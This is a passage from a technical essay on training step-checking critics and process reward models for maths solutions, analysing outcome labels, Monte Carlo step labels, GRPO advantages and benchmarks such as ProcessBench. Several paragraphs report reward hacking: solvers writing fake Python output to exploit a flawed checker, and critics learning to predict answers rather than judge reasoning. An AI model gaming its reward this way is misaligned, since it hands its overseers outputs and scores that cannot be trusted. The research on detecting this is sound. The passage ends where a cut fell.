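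The results are still impressive. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, and its F1 on *ProcessBench*, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. A version of the related Instruct model that wrote out its reasoning before giving labels gained 13.9 points, while a version that gave labels without reasoning gained only 0.7. The improvement did not come simply from becoming better at mathematics, since training the Instruct model to solve problems left its F1 about the same.

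Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went wrong in the way the optimal-verdict calculation would suggest. It quickly became better at judging answers, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. The researchers suspect that it learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution would turn out wrong. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks.

These results are strong evidence that outcome labels can improve step-checking. They are weaker evidence about flawed solutions with right answers, because the F1 score combines them with flawed solutions that have wrong answers. The prompt also helps, because its separate question about the answer removes the penalty for flagging a step.

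*RL Tango* is closer to the single-verdict case. Its critic judges each step and then the whole solution, and is rewarded for matching the answer check. The researchers report that accurate step judgments emerge, but they also describe these judgments as gradually aligning with final correctness. When a solution reaches the right answer despite a faulty step, that alignment means marking the faulty step correct.

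Learning from outcomes also has a theoretical defence. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, it is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. But this result concerns how much data learning takes, and gives no reason to expect that rewarding a model for predicting answers will teach it to judge reasoning.

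### Why more data does not average the error out

Random errors in labels are noise, which a large enough dataset will drown out. Suppose a developer had perfect labels for the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions in *ProcessBench* and flipped 259 of them at random. A critic that judged reasoning perfectly would agree with 74.1% of the labels. That would still earn the most reward a critic could expect without memorising individual examples, because nothing in a solution reveals whether the developer flipped its label.

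Outcome labels are also wrong about 259 of those 1,000 solutions, and the perfect judge of reasoning again scores 74.1%. But a critic that perfectly predicts whether the final answer is right now scores 100%, so a different behaviour earns the most at the same error rate. Collecting more solutions only makes it easier for a critic to learn that predicting answers scores higher than judging reasoning.

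There are also almost no errors in the opposite direction to offset the flawed positives, because sound solutions rarely have wrong answers when the key is correct. In the formula *Checking the Checkers* gives for random errors, the average reward gap between good and bad outputs shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the fraction of bad outputs wrongly rewarded and ρ⁻ is the fraction of good outputs wrongly denied a reward. With 25.9% random flips in each direction, the gap is 0.48, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. On flawed positives the label is always wrong, so the gap is −1.

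Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by training solvers on long decimal sums with errors planted in the checker. They call an error random if, once the true correctness is known, it doesn't depend on the problem or the output, and systematic if it does. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. Wrongly accepting any output that contained a particular word did lasting damage. For these experiments, *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracies of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". In the "python" case, the solvers had learned to write fake Python output instead of doing the sum.

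Those percentages come from solvers exploiting a planted flaw, so they do not carry over to critics. For critics too, though, harm requires a model that can recognise or produce whatever triggers the wrong reward. A persistent error is not enough by itself. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes randomly resampled flips from the fixed errors of real code tests, which accept the same bad programs every time. *Checking the Checkers* describes leaky tests of this kind that inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, because the solver could not exploit them.

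A critic is in a better position to exploit errors in the labels, because the final answer is in the text it reads and it can try to solve the problem itself. It is less clear whether training on outcome labels strengthens the habit of solving the problem. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters only to judge solutions. On average, these models then solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, which fits the idea that judging answers uses the same skill as solving problems. In the TIPS experiments, however, judging improved far more than solving did, and the Instruct model's score on one of two competition tests fell. Critics can evidently get better at predicting outcomes without becoming much better solvers.

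### One training update

Most of these critics learn through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method described earlier that compares several critiques of the same solution. Suppose that three of eight critiques of the marble solution flag the false cancellation and five pass it. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is

√(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484.

The advantages are then

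flagging: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29

passing: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77

The advantage applies to every token in the critique, so training makes the correct explanation of why the 6s can't be cancelled less likely, along with the verdict. A critique that describes the cancellation, dismisses it as harmless and ends with "sound" gets a reward of 1, so training makes that dismissal more likely.

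If *k* of *G* critiques flag the error, each critique that flags it gets an advantage of −√((*G* − *k*)/*k*), and each that passes the solution gets +√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). The penalty on each correct critique is larger when fewer critiques catch the error.

| Critiques that flag the error, out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of flagging | Advantage of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
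| 5 | 0.375 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | none flag it | 0 |

Some versions of GRPO, including those used for TIPS and by Agnihotri and Kapoor, don't divide by the standard deviation. With three flags, the advantages are then −0.625 and +0.375, which have the same signs as they do with the division.

Once all eight critiques pass the solution, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations that divide by it add a small constant.) The critic stops learning from this solution and its verdict stays lenient, because no critique earned a higher reward by being stricter. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar stall when their checker accepted answers that were merely close. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly every output, leaving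 little useful signal.

The pressure against flagging the error weakens as flags become rare. If the critic still flags the error in 5% of its critiques, there is a 66% chance that a group of eight contains no flag and produces no update. Most of the remaining groups contain a single flag, which is penalised heavily. A critic that flags the error every time also gets no update, since all eight critiques earn 0. The penalty begins when one critique misses the error and earns 1.

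Flawed solutions with wrong answers have the opposite effect, because the outcome labels reward critiques that flag their errors. If the marble solution had ended in a wrong answer and three of eight critiques had flagged the error, flagging would have an advantage of +1.29 and passing −0.77. The Omni-MATH data contain 500 flawed solutions with wrong answers and 259 with right ones, so a critic that cannot tell the two groups apart is trained, on balance, to flag errors. The outcome labels do harm as the critic learns to tell the groups apart, because it can then keep the reward for flagging errors when the answer is wrong and avoid the penalty for flagging them when the answer is right.

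### Monte Carlo step labels

The trouble comes from giving a whole solution one label, so an obvious response is to label each step. Monte Carlo labeling does this without human annotators. A program cuts the solution off after a step, has a solver finish it several times, and compares the final answers with the answer key. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step on solutions to about 500,000 problems.

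There are two common ways to turn the completions into a label, which Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, write as formulas. If *K* is the number of completions, then

soft label = (completions that reach the right answer) / *K*

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

If we cut the marble solution off after step 2, the text ends with "16/64 = 1/4" and the solver only has to state the answer. All eight completions reach 1/4 unless the solver redoes the calculation and makes a new mistake. The soft and hard labels are then both 1, just as they would be if step 2 had divided both numbers by 16. The false cancellation is again labeled correct, because the labels depend on whether the completions match the answer key.

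The hard label is also weak for right-answer solutions because the original solution already shows that the right answer can be reached from every step. If the program counted the original as one of the completions, every step would get the label "correct", as in *FreePRM*. With fresh completions, a step gets the label "incorrect" only if they all fail where the original succeeded. That may happen when the solver was lucky, but it will not happen when the error does not affect the answer, and it is unlikely when the solver has memorised the answer and can reach it from almost any starting point.

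### Hard labels, soft labels and thresholds

A developer can require more than one success before calling a step correct. *DeepCritic* required more than half of the attempts to succeed. Such a threshold can help with errors that the solver only sometimes repairs, but not with the marble solution, where all eight attempts succeed.

Suppose a step wrongly reduces 16/64 to 1/5. A strong solver may notice the mistake while finishing the solution, redo the division and reach 1/4. Xie and colleagues identify such self-correction as a main source of wrong steps labelled correct. They also describe sound steps that are labelled incorrect because the solver fails later. The next table gives the chance that a step is labelled "correct" from eight completions, depending on how often a completion succeeds.

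| Chance that one completion succeeds | Label "correct" if any of 8 succeed | Label "correct" if more than half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 94% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 36% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 99.5% |

Each row applies equally to valid and wrong steps. If the solver repairs a wrong step one time in ten, that step gets the label "correct" 57% of the time, and so does a valid first step on a problem that the solver solves one time in ten. Raising the threshold rejects nearly all the steps in that row, both valid and wrong.

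Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that the resulting models got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend calling a step wrong only if all eight completions fail. This is the most lenient rule available, and it probably works best because it spares valid steps on hard problems, but it is also the least able to catch flawed reasoning in solutions with right final answers.

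Soft labels remove the need for a threshold but keep the ambiguity. With eight completions, a label of 0.25 may mean that the step is wrong and the solver repaired it twice, or that the step is right and the solver failed six times. Eight completions also give only a crude estimate of the solver's success rate. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between models trained on hard and soft labels before filtering the data, but hard labels did substantially better after filtering. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that soft labels wrongly give many valid steps a value below 1.

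### What a Monte Carlo label measures

More completions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still estimate the solver's chance of reaching the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts this kind of future success is called a value model. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, explains that a score trained to predict the final reward from an unfinished response reflects the expected outcome, "not intrinsic prefix quality", and depends on which model writes the rest.

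A Monte Carlo label depends on which solver continues the solution, although that has no bearing on whether a step follows from the previous ones. If a weak solver replaces a strong one, the label on a valid step can change from correct to wrong. The label also depends on the numbers in the problem, even when the rule applied is the same. Cancelling the 6s is labelled correct in 16/64 but wrong in 16/65, unless the solver repairs the error.

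A stronger solver does not reliably fix this. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 solvers, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The labels matched on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, and the 32-billion-parameter general model did slightly worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter math model. Some mismatches are probably human mistakes, since *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that about 20% of those human labels are wrong. But while a stronger solver can finish more valid solutions, and so mark fewer valid steps as wrong, it can also recover from more invalid steps and mark them as correct.

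These labels are useful as estimates of future success. A search program can use them to continue the unfinished solution most likely to reach the right answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also proves that an advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward when completions or a verifier are available. A step's advantage here is how much it changes the expected outcome compared with the solver's usual next step. This is useful for teaching a solver to reach right answers. But if the solver would almost certainly have reached 1/4 from step 1, the false cancellation and a valid reduction of the fraction both have an advantage of about zero.

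## Testing what critics learn from these labels

The reward calculation predicts that a critic trained on outcome labels will shift toward judging answers instead of reasoning, but it can't be used to predict how large the shift will be in a real critic. A developer can measure the shift by scoring the critic separately on three groups of solutions, before and after training.

### Three groups of solutions

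An answer key can identify the solutions with wrong answers. People then have to sort the right-answer solutions into flawed positives and sound solutions, as in an audit.

| Group | A critic that judges reasoning | A critic that judges answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Flags it | Flags it |
| Flawed positive | Flags it | Passes it |
| Right answer, sound reasoning | Passes it | Passes it |

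Only the flawed positives distinguish the two critics. The sound solutions serve as a control, because a critic that flags everything also catches every flawed positive. A critic that looks only at the answer will flag both kinds of solution about equally often, since both have right answers.

Suppose a test set has 500 wrong-answer solutions, 100 flawed positives and 400 sound solutions, and a critic's results change like this:

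| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer solutions flagged | 70% | 95% |
| Flawed positives flagged | 60% | 20% |
| Sound solutions flagged | 15% | 5% |
| Verdicts that match the answer key | 73% | 93.5% |
| Verdicts that are right about the reasoning | 75% | 87.5% |

Both overall scores improve, including the one based on reasoning, because flawed positives make up only a tenth of the set. But after training, the critic misses 80 of the 100 flawed positives, up from 40. Some of the added misses may occur because the critic has become less likely to flag any solution with a right answer. If the critic gives probabilities, the developer can set the cutoff so that the false-alarm rate is the same before and after training, then compare again.

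A right verdict can also come with a bad critique. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an untrained verifier that rejected a wrong solution to a square-packing problem even though its written feedback concluded that the answer was correct. The developer should therefore count how often the critic identifies the faulty step, as well as how often its verdict is "flawed".

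Pairs of solutions that make the same mistake, but where only one reaches the right answer, give a clearer test. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, while cancelling them in 16/65 gives 1/5, which is wrong. A critic that flags only the second solution is probably reacting to the answer. Separating the problems the critic can solve from those it can't also helps, because the reward for ignoring flawed reasoning is strongest where the critic can work out the answer itself.

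### What the usual scores leave out

Accuracy against the answer key is no use for this purpose, because it counts every caught flawed positive as a mistake.

Another common test has a model pick the best of several solutions. This can penalize the model for marking down a flawed positive. Catching one never directly raises the score, because a sound solution with the same answer scores the same.

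Catching flawed reasoning in solutions with right final answers may still help a developer who only cares about the answers. *PRIME* (2026) compares two rewards for training solvers, one that checks only the final answer and one that also has GPT-OSS-120B check the reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 41.70% accuracy when trained with the reasoning check and 37.12% without it.

The usual score on *ProcessBench* is better, because it uses human labels. Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies for each problem set. One, *e*, is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names the exact first-error index. The other, *s*, is the share of sound solutions for which it answers −1. The score is their harmonic mean:

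F1 = 2*es* / (*e* + *s*)

A model that passes everything has *e* = 0 and scores 0, and a model that flags everything also scores 0. But of the 2,221 flawed solutions in the benchmark, 1,700 have wrong answers and only 521 are flawed positives.

A critic that found the first error in every wrong-answer solution and passed every right-answer one would miss all 521 solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Its F1 would still be 98.3 on GSM8K, 91.4 on MATH, 86.1 on OlympiadBench and 79.4 on Omni-MATH. The average, 88.8, is higher than the 87.9 scored by OpenAI's o1-mini, the best model Zheng and colleagues tested.

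The separate accuracies sometimes give more information. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini found the first error in 74.8% of the flawed solutions, or about 568 of 759. Only 500 of the 759 had wrong final answers, so o1-mini must have found the error in at least 68 of the 259 flawed positives. The true number could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the published score.

Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench to measure this skill directly. It contains only right-answer solutions from *ProcessBench*, both sound and flawed, and uses two main measures:

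precision = flawed positives flagged / all solutions flagged

recall = flawed positives flagged / all flawed positives

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 2025 model, has a recall of 97.9% but a precision of 69.4%, so nearly a third of its flags are false alarms. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, from 2024, has a recall of 43.8% and a precision of 58.0%. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it isn't comparable to the *ProcessBench* F1.

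FlawedPositiveBench counts any flag on a flawed solution toward recall, even one on the wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, flags 83.5% of the flawed positives in this benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues found that it identified the right step in only about 56% of the flawed positives in *ProcessBench*. FlawedPositiveBench's prompts for written judges also include the reference answer, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. The results may therefore not carry over to a critic that judges solutions without it.

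Precision depends on how common flawed positives are in the test set, so the false-alarm rate, the share of sound solutions a critic flags, is easier to compare across datasets. Qwen3-32B has a precision of 85.1% and a recall of 90.8% on FlawedPositiveBench. If 31% of the solutions there are flawed, as in the right-answer half of *ProcessBench*, the model's false-alarm rate is about 7%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 41% on a set where only 5% of right-answer solutions are flawed.

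The GSM8K part of *ProcessBench* has only seven flawed positives, so scores on it should be read with particular care. A model that finds three of them scores 42.9%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 82%. These seven also distort averages that weight each problem set equally, as Zhang and colleagues' do. By that average, the process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B finds 27.8% of the errors in flawed positives and EurusPRM-Stage1 finds 23.5%. Weighting every solution equally reverses their order, to 16.5% and 21.1%.

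### Process reward models trained on different labels

The most useful comparison of labels comes from Zhang and colleagues in January 2025, who trained process reward models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on step labels from different sources. Two models learned from the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo step labels and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was prompted to judge each step. A third learned from about 264,000 human-labelled examples, all from the MATH dataset, and a fourth from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of Monte Carlo step labels.

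| Source of step labels | Examples | Accuracy, best of 8 | Average *ProcessBench* F1 | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 4% | 95% |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12% | 54% |
| Judge model (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22% | 95% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 30% | 86% |

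The Math-Shepherd model came last on both tests, but the other three models ranked in opposite orders on best-of-8 selection and *ProcessBench*. This reversal is weak evidence that worse labels help selection, because the four models' best-of-8 results differ by only 1.6 points. None of the models beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The table is much stronger evidence that selection is a poor test of error-finding, because the same four models differ by almost 28 points on *ProcessBench*.

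Comparing the two models trained on the same 860,000 solutions comes closest to testing the labels alone. The overall gap between them comes partly from flagging sound solutions, as well as from missing flaws. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels wrongly flagged 46% of sound solutions, and the model trained on judge labels 5%. This fits the other weakness of Monte Carlo labelling, which marks valid steps as wrong when the solver can't finish a hard problem. On the easy GSM8K problems, where solvers seldom fail that way, the Monte Carlo model did better, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9.

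Zhang and colleagues also scored models on the 521 flawed positives alone. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels named the faulty step in 3.8% of them, and the model trained on human labels did so in 38.2%. Those averages give the seven GSM8K cases a quarter of the weight. Weighting every solution equally gives 3.6% and 33.4%, which is still a large difference.

A model could miss these errors because it is bad at finding errors of any kind. We can check this by subtracting the flawed positives from the published totals, which leaves each model's results on wrong-answer solutions. The table shows how often each model named the first faulty step.

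| Problem set | Math-Shepherd labels: wrong answers | Math-Shepherd labels: flawed positives | Human labels: wrong answers | Human labels: flawed positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21% | 10% | 48% | 50% |
| OlympiadBench | 8% | 4% | 37% | 32% |
| Omni-MATH | 5% | 1% | 31% | 28% |

The model trained on human labels did almost as well on flawed positives (solutions with flawed reasoning but right final answers) as on wrong-answer solutions from the same problem set. The model trained on Math-Shepherd labels was at least twice as likely to find an error when it led to a wrong answer than when the final answer was right, as one would expect from labels that approve a false step whenever the solver still reaches the right answer.

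However, the two training sets differ in their solutions as well as their labels, and the human-labelled set is smaller. Zhang and colleagues' own datasets support the same conclusion. The models trained on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels ranked in one order on best-of-8 selection and in the reverse order on flawed positives. The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same solutions, so different training problems can't explain why the judge-labelled model did better than the Monte Carlo one on flawed positives.

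The gap does not appear in every model trained this way. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an earlier model whose step labels also came from Monte Carlo estimates, found the error in 15% of the flawed positives on Omni-MATH and in 14% of the wrong-answer solutions. It also flagged 27% of the sound solutions there, so it may have found some of these errors by chance because it flags solutions often.

The results for EurusPRM-Stage1 show why the control group matters. The model was trained on labels for whole responses, from which the method derives scores for individual steps, so it is closer than the Monte Carlo models to a critic trained on outcome labels. It found the error in 20% of the flawed positives on Omni-MATH, well above the 1% in the table, but it also flagged more than 75% of the sound solutions. The 20% is therefore little evidence that it can tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

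### Low scores on the final step

The scores of process reward models also hint at how the models reach a judgment. Developers often summarize a solution by its lowest step score or by the product of all its step scores, so a single very low score can decide the result. In their best-of-8 test, Zhang and colleagues found that EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B each gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

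The final step usually states the answer, and most reasoning goes wrong before it. In *ProcessBench*, solutions average between five and nine steps, and a large share of first errors occur in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and in the second to sixth on the harder sets. Those solutions come from a wider mix of solvers than the best-of-8 solutions, so the comparison is rough, but 40% is far more than one would expect if the models were detecting the first error.

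A second experiment supports this reading. For several models trained on Monte Carlo labels, the final step's score alone picked better solutions than the lowest step score or the product of the step scores. For models trained on human or judge labels, the lowest score or the product worked better. A Monte Carlo model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. Once the solution has stated its answer, that chance no longer depends on how the solver continues, so the last score is the model's best estimate of whether the answer is right.

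Zhang and colleagues blame the shift on developers who optimize their models for best-of-N selection. The labels could also explain it. The two explanations are hard to separate because a developer who picks training methods by their best-of-N results has little reason to abandon labels that favor judging a solution by its final answer.

A low final score doesn't always mean that a model has ignored the steps. The score may have dropped a little at an early mistake, then further when the wrong answer confirmed the problem. Flawed positives are a better test because their correct final answers don't confirm the mistake.

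### Written critics that learn to judge answers

The evidence so far concerns models that give numerical scores. A critic that writes out its reasoning may learn differently. Training a process reward model on Monte Carlo labels explicitly teaches it that certain false steps are correct. A critic that writes out its reasoning and is trained by reinforcement learning on outcome labels gets no label for any step, and the reward affects how it judges steps only through its final verdict.

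Written critics learn from outcome labels. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on solutions by a different solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The 1.5-billion-parameter critic's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter critic's rose from 64.5% to 69.5%. The labels in this test also came from the answer key, so the critics could have improved either by reading the steps more carefully or by getting better at predicting answers.

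*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) examines models trained to solve problems in several domains and tests how well they judge their own solutions when they see either only the final answer or all the reasoning. As the models became better solvers, they got better at judging from the answer but sometimes got worse at judging from the full reasoning. These models weren't trained as critics, so the result doesn't show how outcome labels affect critics. But it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a model that gets better at judging answers will also get better at judging reasoning.

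### Wrong sentences in search answers

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how reinforcement learning changes a critic that writes out its judgments. The critic reads a question from a Chinese search engine, some supporting documents and an answer, then decides whether each sentence of the answer is supported by the documents and whether it is true. These judgments can differ. For example, a document may correctly say that the novel *1984* came out in 1949, but an answer that gives 1949 as the year George Orwell wrote it is wrong.

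The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and fine-tuned it on human labels and explanations. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

- a reward for correct judgments about whether each sentence was true
- the same reward plus a smaller one for correct judgments about the documents' support
- both of these, plus a bonus for catching a wrong sentence and a penalty for missing one

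The critic's F1 score on wrong sentences, which combines precision and recall, fell steadily during training under both rewards without the bonus. With the bonus, it rose slightly, from 0.338 after fine-tuning to 0.345 after reinforcement learning. The critic's success rate at identifying the worst of several answers to a question stayed fairly stable under all three rewards, so training without the bonus mainly hurt its ability to find individual wrong sentences.

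Outcome labels can't have caused this, although it resembles their effect. People labelled every sentence, no answer key was used, and the reward favored flagging wrong sentences. The data contained no equivalent of a flawed positive labelled "sound".

Ma and colleagues point to the imbalance in their data, where 86.9% of the sentences are correct. This favors a critic that rarely flags anything. If, for illustration, the critic gained an extra half point for flagging a wrong sentence and lost half a point for missing one, flagging would give the higher expected reward once the probability of error passed one third, instead of one half. Ma and colleagues also suspect that their task leaves little room for reinforcement learning to discover new ways of reasoning, unlike mathematics, where a problem may have many plausible solution paths.

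The imbalance, at least, carries over to mathematics when a critic judges individual steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor count 16,548 labelled steps in *ProcessBench*. Each of the 2,221 flawed solutions has one first error, so about 13% of the steps are wrong, almost exactly the proportion of wrong sentences in the search data. A critic that gives one verdict per solution doesn't have this problem if the developer balances the verdicts.

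A more serious difference is that many of the errors in search answers concern facts, and a critic may need outside knowledge to spot them. A false step in a math solution usually contradicts something the critic can check from the problem and the earlier steps. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a critic worse at finding errors even when the labels are right, but it does not measure how much harm wrong labels do in mathematics.

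### Finding wrong steps without step labels

*RL Tango* provides contrary evidence. Its verifier, which starts from Qwen2.5-7B, receives 1 point if its final verdict matches the answer check and up to 0.8 points for following a format that requires a justification for every step. The format points encourage the verifier to discuss each step, but it receives no points for judging a step correctly.

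After training, the verifier averaged an F1 of 43.9 on *ProcessBench*, the best result among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the paper's comparison and ahead of Skywork-PRM-7B at 42.1. Its lead came from the harder problems, where it scored 37.8 on OlympiadBench and 36.3 on Omni-MATH. On those two sets it also beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times its size.

But the comparison leaves out stronger models of the same size. Zheng and colleagues had already reported 56.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels. *RL Tango* is therefore good evidence that a critic can learn to find wrong steps without step labels, but not that outcome labels work as well as human ones. The paper also gives no *ProcessBench* score for its verifier before training. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.6, which is a rough baseline.

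The *ProcessBench* scores include flawed positives, but the paper doesn't report them separately. On Omni-MATH, a critic could score as high as 79.4 without catching any of them, so the verifier's score of 36.3 doesn't show whether it caught any.

A second experiment in the same paper tracks the verifier's step judgments during training. The solver has to join the last letters of several words, taking one word per step, so the answer for "marble bag red" is "egd". Programs can label every step of this task. The verifier learned only from the final answers, but its step judgments improved along with its final verdicts. However, flawed positives hardly occur in this task. If the solver takes "l" from "marble", the answer comes out as "lgd" and is marked wrong. The experiment shows that outcome labels can teach step-checking when almost every wrong step spoils the answer, which is not the case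 for olympiad problems.

### How both results can hold

The results of *RL Tango* and the search study conflict less than they seem to. In *ProcessBench*, 77% of flawed solutions have wrong answers, and an outcome label rewards the critic for flagging solutions like these. A verifier can improve enough on this group to raise its average score while learning to ignore errors in solutions with right answers.

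Both studies also found that a critic increasingly predicts the more common label, which was "incorrect" early in *RL Tango*'s training and "correct" in the search data. Neither experiment isolates the effect of mislabeling a flawed positive.

An experiment to test this would train copies of the same written critic on the same solutions, for the same number of updates. One copy would use outcome labels. Another would use the same labels, except that people would relabel the flawed positives as "flawed". In a balanced training set with a flawed-positive rate of 20%, this would change only 10% of the labels. A third copy could use the corrected labels with the same number flipped at random, half in each direction, to show whether systematic errors do more harm than random ones. The three-group test would show whether the copies differ mainly on flawed positives.

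The prompts and answer formats need to stay the same too. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three kinds of written verifier: one that outputs only whether the answer is correct, one that judges each step, and one that explains each step before judging it. Comparing them can show which format works best, but what the model has to learn changes along with the format, so either could cause any difference in results.

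### Newer models

Some recent models can detect most flawed positives before they are trained as critics. In 2025, Qwen3-32B achieved 90.8% recall on FlawedPositiveBench, though it saw the reference answer and didn't have to name the right step. Such a model could lose much of this ability if trained on outcome labels. In the 2026 test with planted errors, however, the judges accepted most solutions with wrong reasoning but a correct final answer. The two tests used different judges, prompts and kinds of errors, so a developer should measure the starting model on the solutions the critic will read.

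In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor reported an average *ProcessBench* F1 of 77.2 for their 26-billion-parameter judge, which had no training on step labels. It scored 73.7 on Omni-MATH, compared with 64.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in their tests. The judge picks an option without writing a critique, so the result does not cover critics that write critiques. The scores also combine wrong-answer solutions with solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and a critic could score higher by finding errors only in the wrong-answer solutions.

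The same researchers used 800 solutions with wrong answers to test, without human step labels, whether the judge finds real errors. They had the solver restart each solution just before the step the judge had flagged, and again just after it. The solver reached the right answer in 13.3% of attempts that started before the step and 6.9% of those that started after it. For a step chosen at random, the two rates were almost the same. This test can check whether a critic has found a harmful step, but like Monte Carlo step labels, it misses errors that leave the answer unchanged, so it can't replace human labels for flawed positives.

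## Replacing the answer label with step annotations

The most direct way to remove the penalty is to train the critic on step labels from someone who has read the solution. In the marble solution, an annotator marks step 2 as the first error, so the critic is rewarded for answering 2 whether or not the final answer is right. In the earlier example of eight critiques, this reverses the sign of the advantages, so training makes the correct critiques more likely.

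A critic also can no longer earn full reward just by working out the answer. Even if it knows that 1/4 is correct, it still has to check the steps. But a right answer is still evidence of sound reasoning, and strong evidence where flawed positives are rare. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems are flawed, so a critic that passes them all unread still collects 96.5% of the available reward on them. At the Omni-MATH rate, it collects 48.2%. Correct labels therefore give the critic a strong reason to read right-answer solutions only if the training set contains enough flawed ones.

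Paying only for the exact index has a side effect. Suppose a critic puts the probability that a solution contains an error at *u*, and its chance of naming the same step as the annotator, if there is one, at *m*. With a reward of 1 for the exact index and 0 otherwise,

expected reward for naming a step = *um*

expected reward for answering −1 = 1 − *u*

Naming a step scores higher on average than keeping quiet only if *u* is above 1/(1 + *m*). This threshold is one half for a critic that can always locate the error, but two thirds if *m* is 0.5, which is roughly how often the two reviews of the physics solutions named the same step. With *m* at 0.5, a critic that is 60% sure of an error would average 0.30 by flagging it and 0.40 by keeping quiet. The higher threshold matters little for wrong-answer solutions, where the critic can be nearly certain that there is an error somewhere, but it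 matters more for flawed positives.

### PRM800K

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, is the human-labelled dataset that developers most often use for this purpose. It has 75,000 solutions to about 12,000 problems. For most solutions, the labeller stopped at the first bad step, so the data directly give the index of the first error.

Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative, including a true statement that the reader cannot easily check. This is stricter than the rule of Yeadon and colleagues, who count only false claims. The labelling instructions are also strict about skipped cases. In one example, a proof that the solutions of *x*² + *x* = 0 are integers divides by *x* on the assumption that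 it isn't zero, finds −1 and stops. The last step counts as bad because the proof never considers *x* = 0, even though the conclusion is true because 0 is also an integer.

The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one method. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept inserting such questions during the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too low.

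The set has limits for training a critic. All the problems come from MATH, and all the solutions come from one solver, a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had fine-tuned to write one step per line. Only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer, so the set can't contain many flawed positives. The share is low because the researchers mostly showed labellers wrong-answer solutions that their current reward model rated highly. They chose these because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

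That shortage seems to do less harm than expected. The human-labelled examples in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues came from PRM800K, and the model trained on them did almost as well on flawed positives as on wrong-answer solutions. A model can apparently learn to check steps mostly from solutions with wrong answers and then apply this to solutions with right answers, as long as the labels don't train it to accept a bad step when the final answer is right.

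### Human and automatic labels in *DeepCritic*

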